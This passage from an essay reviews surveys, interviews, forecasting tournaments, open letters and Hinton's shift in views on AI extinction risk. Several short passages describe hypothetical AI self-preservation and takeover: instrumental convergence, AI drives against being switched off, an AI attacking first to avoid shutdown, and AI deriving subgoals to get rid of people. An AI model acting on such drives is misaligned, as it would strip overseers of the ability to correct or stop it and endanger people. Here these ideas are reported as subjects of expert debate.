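Field also asked people how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any goal. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for running Wiener's bottle factory would both get more done if they had more computers and nobody switched them off, so they could seek these things without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake. If the idea is right, AI can have drives that its designers did not put there, contrary to what some people expect.

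The abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% had. In those results, 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Because the 63% includes people who had heard of the idea, the total is probably higher than 37%.

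The people who knew these terms were somewhat more worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that AI would remain a tool without goals (29% against 41%). They were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

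Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety rather than from disagreeing with it. This may be true, for example, of researchers who know the subject only from films about killer robots.

Causation could equally run the other way. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary, while a researcher who thinks the subject is confused will probably stop after an article or two.

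The mix of professions could also produce the link without either of these things happening. Suppose 10 of 100 respondents are safety researchers, who all know a term and are all worried. Of the other 90, 20 know the term and 70 don't, and half of each group is worried, so knowing the term makes no difference among them. But in the whole sample, 20 of the 30 people who know the term are worried (67%), compared with 35 of the 70 who don't (50%). Field's safety researchers mostly came from a programme for people who care about AI safety, so something like this probably explains part of his result.

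Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 43% had little or no familiarity with the term "empirical risk minimisation", which roughly means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Machine-learning researchers do this all the time. Similarly, about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the name for the argument. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could reverse Field's argument.

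A small experiment within the survey provides more direct evidence about the cause. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

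The warnings had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause of doubt. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could not have detected a

 small or moderate effect, and people learn little from a few minutes of reading. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, which fits poorly with his other suggestion, that sceptics mainly lack information. A proper test of that suggestion would require teaching a random group of researchers the arguments in some depth and asking for their views again months later.

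### Interviews on automating AI research

By 2025, researchers at the leading companies were discussing a more specific danger, that AI would take over AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about it in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The others came from other companies and nonprofits.

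Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, participants feared AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt or people could understand it. Six mentioned that whoever automated research first might gain a lead nobody could close, and six mentioned researchers losing their own jobs or relevance.

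More than half of the 20 who called automation a severe risk also expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues found such doubts in 16 of the 25 interviews, for technical reasons such as a shortage of computing power or data, so at least 11 participants must have expressed both views. One company researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try" and expected gradual change instead.

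The 25 were also not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed with one another, which makes the interviews a better source of arguments, but 20 out of 25 doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers think the same. Most of the people they approached had already thought about the subject, and one doctoral student said that most AI researchers probably didn't think about it at all.

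Seventeen participants broadly expected AI to become very good at programming first and then at machine-learning research, gradually leaving people with less to do. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder for AI. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. AI has since come up with research ideas of its own, as Conitzer saw in mechanism design, but it may take years to tell whether a new research direction is valuable, so part of the student's objection still holds.

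### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups had exceptions, including one professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a doctoral student.

The two groups also described very different workplaces. All of the company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that people in universities who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". These remarks closely match what Conitzer wrote about academics in 2016, and suggest that the stigma around such talk persisted in universities after it had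 largely disappeared inside the companies.

Company researchers thought that experience explained the difference. One said that people inside the companies remembered the arguments against rapid progress from two and four years earlier, and had watched them turn out to be false. This experience is an advantage, though remembering only the failed objections would give a lopsided record. Participants also suggested that people who believe strongly in AGI tend to leave universities for these companies, and that the companies' need to impress investors rewards exaggeration.

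The interviews can't separate the effects of experience from those of selection, which would require following the same researchers from before they joined a company until some years after. In these interviews, the people closest to the most advanced systems were generally the more confident ones. This casts some doubt on the idea, which O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports, that "distance lends enchantment" and that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it.

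Karanam reports no such gap in the UCL survey, where academics and people in industry named existential risk equally often. But most AI jobs in industry are not at the few companies that build the most advanced models, and a person may expect AI to automate research without making extinction their main worry. The gap between these companies and the universities may also be largely American, though the evidence for this is only one person's impression. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications and making money.

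### How fast AI should develop

Researchers' worries matter for policy partly because they influence what researchers want to happen next. According to Tech Brew, four in ten respondents to the UCL survey disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed. The rest, about three in ten, took neither side.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question gave no definition of AGI and no date, so the 51% may include both people who expect it in five years and people who expect it in 500. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. These may be different people, but one person could also hold both views, since someone who thinks AGI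 will come whatever anyone does may see little use in delay.

Among Field's respondents, safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", and people in industry were more divided. The 25 interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A threshold like "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to enforce, while a precise test score may have little to do with the danger. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could check whether companies were complying, or feared that early limits would block useful work. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research was done by AI.

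Support for a slowdown seemed to have grown by November 2026. On 7 November, Sandle reported on the survey that found a majority for slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, and wrote that unease about the pace of development was no longer limited to a small group of safety campaigners.

That majority can't be compared directly with the 40% who disagreed with UCL's statement in 2024. Someone satisfied with the present speed would reject "as quickly as possible" but would not support a slowdown. UCL's statement also covers all AI, including software that analyzes medical scans, whereas the 2026 result covers only the most advanced systems. Someone could want faster progress in medical AI while also wanting to halt work on the largest models.

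Still, almost everyone who wanted to slow AI down in general should have disagreed with UCL's statement, so 40% is a rough upper limit on support for a general slowdown among its respondents. If the two surveys had reached similar people, a majority in 2026 would suggest that opinion had moved, or that researchers worry much more about the most advanced systems than about AI as a whole. But only 4.3% of the people UCL emailed responded, so a modest difference in who chose to take part could produce a gap of ten or fifteen points without anyone changing their mind.

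## Forecasting tournaments and persuasion studies

People usually answer surveys alone, in less than an hour, and rarely have to defend their answers. In a forecasting tournament, people spend weeks on their estimates, argue with others who disagree, and can earn money for accuracy. If estimates of AI risk are only first impressions, they should change considerably in a tournament.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

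The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, organised it with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

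The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Most superforecasters earn that title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their record is mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers are known within two years.

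Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers formed mixed teams, which argued again and wrote up the best reasons on each side. Finally, each team read another team's reasons, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult because nobody would survive to collect the prize if it happened. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had explained before the tournament began. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning more if those guesses were close. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive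 explanations. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to understand views they don't share, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe, which helps accuracy only if the others are roughly right.

### The forecasts for AI and for all causes

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives those for AI alone.

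| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The expert medians for AI come from the participants who counted as AI experts, only about 30 people. These medians also cover a narrower outcome than ESPAI's 5%, because the tournament would not count it as extinction if eight billion people were alive but had permanently lost control to machines.

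Few of these experts seem to have been AI researchers of the kind that ESPAI surveys. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for four months were probably unusually interested in existential risk, even compared with other experts on it.

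The two groups disagreed partly about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The experts' median for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' at first and six times once both groups assumed AGI, while for 2200 it was little more than twice as high. These ratios are rough because the wording about extinction changed slightly between the questions.

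In their written arguments, doubters also said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that it might prefer to look for resources in space. Worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being switched off or use up resources that people need, and that it might need to succeed only once.

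The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as the risk with the least funding relative to need.

### Why so few people changed their minds

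After four months of discussion, with prizes for persuading others, neither side had changed the other's forecasts much. The AI experts' final median probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome would come too late to embarrass them. The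 most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants offered more ordinary explanations. McCluskey complained that the debate covered 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate instead on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by then. McCluskey did win over someone who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect, after pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He made less progress with the many superforecasters who, influenced by old failed predictions, still suspected in 2022 that recent advances in AI were hype.

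Some of these explanations do not apply to a follow-up study, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller number of sceptics and worried participants to discuss only AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much toward the other. The two sides were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

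The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many people who sound dismissive of AI risk may therefore mainly doubt that the danger will come this century.

### Scoring the tournament in 2025

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

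| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is limited evidence, because events given a 2.3% chance sometimes happen and the four results are not independent, since all of them came from better language models. Still, anyone who initially trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should now trust the experts more.

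Over all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse there. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters tend to doubt that new technology will arrive quickly, which helped them with hydrogen but hurt them with AI. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

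The misses are stronger evidence about how fast AI improves than about how dangerous it is. If the superforecasters gave low odds of extinction partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise them. But their own answers suggest a limited increase, since even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was only 1%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption. They might give a higher number for AGI in 2030, which would leave less time to prepare. Someone who thinks AGI will be powerful but manageable can be wrong in every forecast about mathematics competitions and still keep the same view of extinction risk.

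Neither accuracy on the 38 questions nor reciprocal scoring shows whose long-range estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, had seemed to favour participants who were less worried about long-term risk. The five AI experts who scored best on it gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the chance of extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But superforecasters outscored experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

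### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to survey the same people monthly for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the panel should help ease the shortage of resolved forecasts that Sarma and colleagues complain about.

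The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how likely 277 experts on its panel thought it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. In August and September 2025, their median estimate for 2040 was 60%. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. This standard was easier to meet than ESPAI's, which required AI to work without further human input, because substantial assistance was enough. AI met the panel's standard in November 2026 when it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

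Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts, and the few differences between them could mostly be chance. By contrast, in interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading AI companies were more confident than academics. Such a difference could easily disappear in the panel's averages, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies.

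LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results can't come from a change in who was invited. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. Most individuals changed their answers little, however, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier estimate. Views about AI's importance may also be easier to change than views about extinction.

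In the same survey, experts estimated the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median estimate was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel has also forecast catastrophe, which the tournament defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel chose most of its experts for their standing in computer science, economics, industry or policy, so these forecasts are harder to dismiss as the opinion of people who came to a tournament about extinction. Superforecasters were not always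 less worried than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts.

### The dispute over a question about the panel

In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that could, for instance, outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each was. Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important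 error in the LEAP survey*.

A forecast of a vote is different from a forecast of the world. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it is not. The share of votes she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Someone who thought rapid progress was impossible but didn't trust the panel's judgement could also give a fairly high answer. The question and its descriptions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

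Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but the institute will be able to score the answers by counting votes. He also argued that predictions about the whole panel are useful when an individual member is too stubborn to judge progress fairly. He said critics were making too much of one question out of 18, when several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

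The correction makes the sentence accurate, but what the experts believed remains unknown because nobody knows how many of them answered the question as written. The 23% should not be quoted as experts' probability of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking people for both their own probability and their prediction of the panel's answers, as the 2022 tournament had done for its long-range questions.

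The correction doesn't address Bouchard's further complaint that even the "slow" description included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this very unlikely by 2030, and respondents who agreed had no slower option to choose.

The panel's later question about AGI is clearer, though it still concerns a vote. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% and expected the agreement in 2050, if it happens.

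### How forecasters did on 2025

Another group of forecasters was far more confident of rapid progress. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict what would happen in AI during 2025, and 421 did. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later reviewed their forecasts.

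| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
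| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had mostly foreseen a year of very fast progress on tests. They were less accurate about outcomes outside the tests, expecting about half the revenue that the companies reached and about three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have closed only part of the gap.

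One year of results doesn't confirm the group's fears about extinction. Members who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it later. The results do weaken the idea that hype has simply fooled people who worry about AI catastrophe, since members underestimated AI on most of these measures.

### Reading and listening

Two smaller studies looked at how people respond to particular arguments. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative they found it. They preferred technical material written by machine-learning researchers for their own field, such as a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley.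 Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical argument about power-seeking AI was among the least popular.

This fits what Conitzer wrote about academics' discomfort with speculation, and it suggests that the way outsiders presented the subject had put some researchers off. But a sample of 28 is too small for a detailed ranking, and the study measured approval of the material. A researcher may enjoy a well-written technical post without changing their estimate of the risk.

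The 2026 study at Harvard did measure a change in belief. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event.

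The median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People chose among seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts on the arguments, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The tournament's participants had also either known the arguments before they began or spent months on them, which may be one reason their estimates changed so little.

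Self-selection affects the change in estimates as well as the high starting estimates, because people who chose to attend the talk may be easier to persuade than those who didn't. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Some who answered both may have felt they were expected to give a higher number after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous. Nobody polled the audience again weeks later, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

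The audience was not made up of AI researchers either. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired. Field's small experiment with written warnings came closer to testing AI researchers, and it found no clear effect.

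## Open letters and scientists who changed their minds

Few people in the tournaments changed their estimates, even after months of argument. But in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI scientists, said they had become much more worried about AI. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun saw the same new systems and remained unworried. Tens of thousands of people signed public warnings in 2023, and more did so in 2025.

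### Three public warnings

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if that did not happen quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they did not use the word "extinction".

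The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence, followed in May. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, is nearly as short.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
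| Demand | Pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Extinction | Not by name | In the sentence itself | Only in an introductory paragraph |
| Dates | None for the danger | None | "The coming decade", as the companies' own goal |
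| Signatures | 31,810 | Hundreds | At least 71,390 |

The large signature totals mostly measure how widely a text spread among the public. The Future of Life Institute has reported both 71,390 and 134,015 signatures for the 2025 statement, presumably on different dates, and the lower figure includes 5,000 names from another group's petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories, but also Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the political commentator Steve Bannon.

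The May list is shorter and weighted more toward scientists. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, including LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time. The statement required nothing specific of the companies whose heads signed it, so it was easier for them to sign than a promise to pause would have been.

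### Agreement without a forecast

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May gives no date or probability for extinction, doesn't explain how it might happen, and proposes no remedy. The center trimmed the statement to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible, according to a Verge article that techyes copied.

Suppose one researcher expects AGI by 2030 and sees a 50% chance of extinction. Another expects AGI around 2070 and puts the risk at 2%. A third doubts that AGI is possible but fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague. All three could sign the one-sentence statement. If the organisers had added "by 2040", they would probably have lost the second researcher, and adding "because AI will escape human control" would have lost them the third. If 100 people would sign the original sentence and each added claim loses 30% of those who remain, only 34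 would sign after three additions.

The organisers also wanted to make the subject easier to talk about. They introduced the sentence by explaining that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed a hope to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without losing respect. Yudkowsky had compared AI researchers to students who sat in a smoky room because everyone else looked calm. The eminent signatories' names don't establish whether the danger is real, but they do show that some researchers who seemed calm were hiding worry.

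The 2025 signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The blogger thezvi also signed, but took the much stronger view in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it now. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mentioned chatbots that groom children and companies that make fortunes from advertising.

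The condition of "broad scientific consensus" is also vague. Nobody has said how many scientists must agree, and AI researchers differ so widely about risk that they may never reach a consensus. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who expects the question to be settled in five years could therefore both sign in good faith.

### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a person was willing to support a text publicly. It is weak evidence of their P(doom) and weaker evidence of when they expect AGI. Eric Horvitz, who convened the 2009 panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, signed the May 2023 statement. He may have become more worried, or he may still have thought the risk was small but large enough to deserve attention.

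Gary Marcus signed the March letter, according to an article in The Verge quoted by Joe.My.God. In September 2026, he told his readers not to worry about AI killing all humans by 2030. These positions are consistent because the letter gave several reasons for a pause that are unrelated to extinction.

Letters also have no response rate. ESPAI's organisers know how many people they invited and how many answered, but nobody knows how many researchers read the May sentence and declined to sign. Some may have thought it exaggerated, while others may have agreed with it but disliked the organisers or had an employer who would object. Hinton was already concerned in March but did not sign that month's letter. He later told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google publicly while he worked there.

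People can also share a fear and reject the remedy. Most criticism of the 2025 statement was about feasibility, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Critics argued that a country that stopped alone would fall behind one that kept going. Roussel and colleagues built a simple model in which two countries choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries think that losing control would cost far more than winning would gain, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they are level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race, even though both may be ruined. A researcher who thinks the real world resembles the second case could refuse to sign a call for a ban while being very frightened. (Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement.)

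Roussel and colleagues cite the series of public statements as one sign that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. They may be right about the trend, but the statements are poor evidence for it because each had different wording, publicity and signatories. ESPAI, which used the same question each time, found no rise in the median probability its respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

### Geoffrey Hinton

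In 2023 Hinton mainly changed his view of how soon the danger might come and how strong a competitor AI would be. He had never been a complete sceptic. In the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, he told Bostrom that he did not expect such AI before 2070. Asked whether it would be a force for good, he answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He said he kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) included him in a list of scientists meant to show that concern about superintelligence was respectable.

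Hinton's main argument that spring compared digital computers with brains. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different material, then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their internal numbers. People can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so they have to talk. Bengio, retelling the argument, says speech carries about 39 bits a second. Sending a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each at that rate would take about 13,000 years. Hinton concluded that AI that learned as well as a person would soon know far more than any person could.

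Hinton's argument gives a reason why AI might surpass the human level, but it doesn't show that such AI would harm anyone. It also relies on facts about computers that he had known for decades, which began to alarm him when language models started to work so well. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

Hinton has since shortened his timeline again. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of his BBC interview in September 2026, says he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. His estimate of the probability has changed much less. He spoke of roughly 10% in 2023, raised the figure a year later, and in October 2026 gave 10% to 20% for extinction within the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

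Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objects that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. Hinton largely agrees. He says he isn't predicting anything and only wants people to understand that the danger is real, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. That is a fair use of a rough number, but he also told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that 1% would be a silly answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, ruling out 1% needs a separate argument.

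Hinton now puts more weight on the danger from AI itself than he did in 2015. He warns that even without a malicious user, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", an idea known as instrumental convergence (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He spoke at a briefing for US senators that month. In November, he was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

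### Yoshua Bengio

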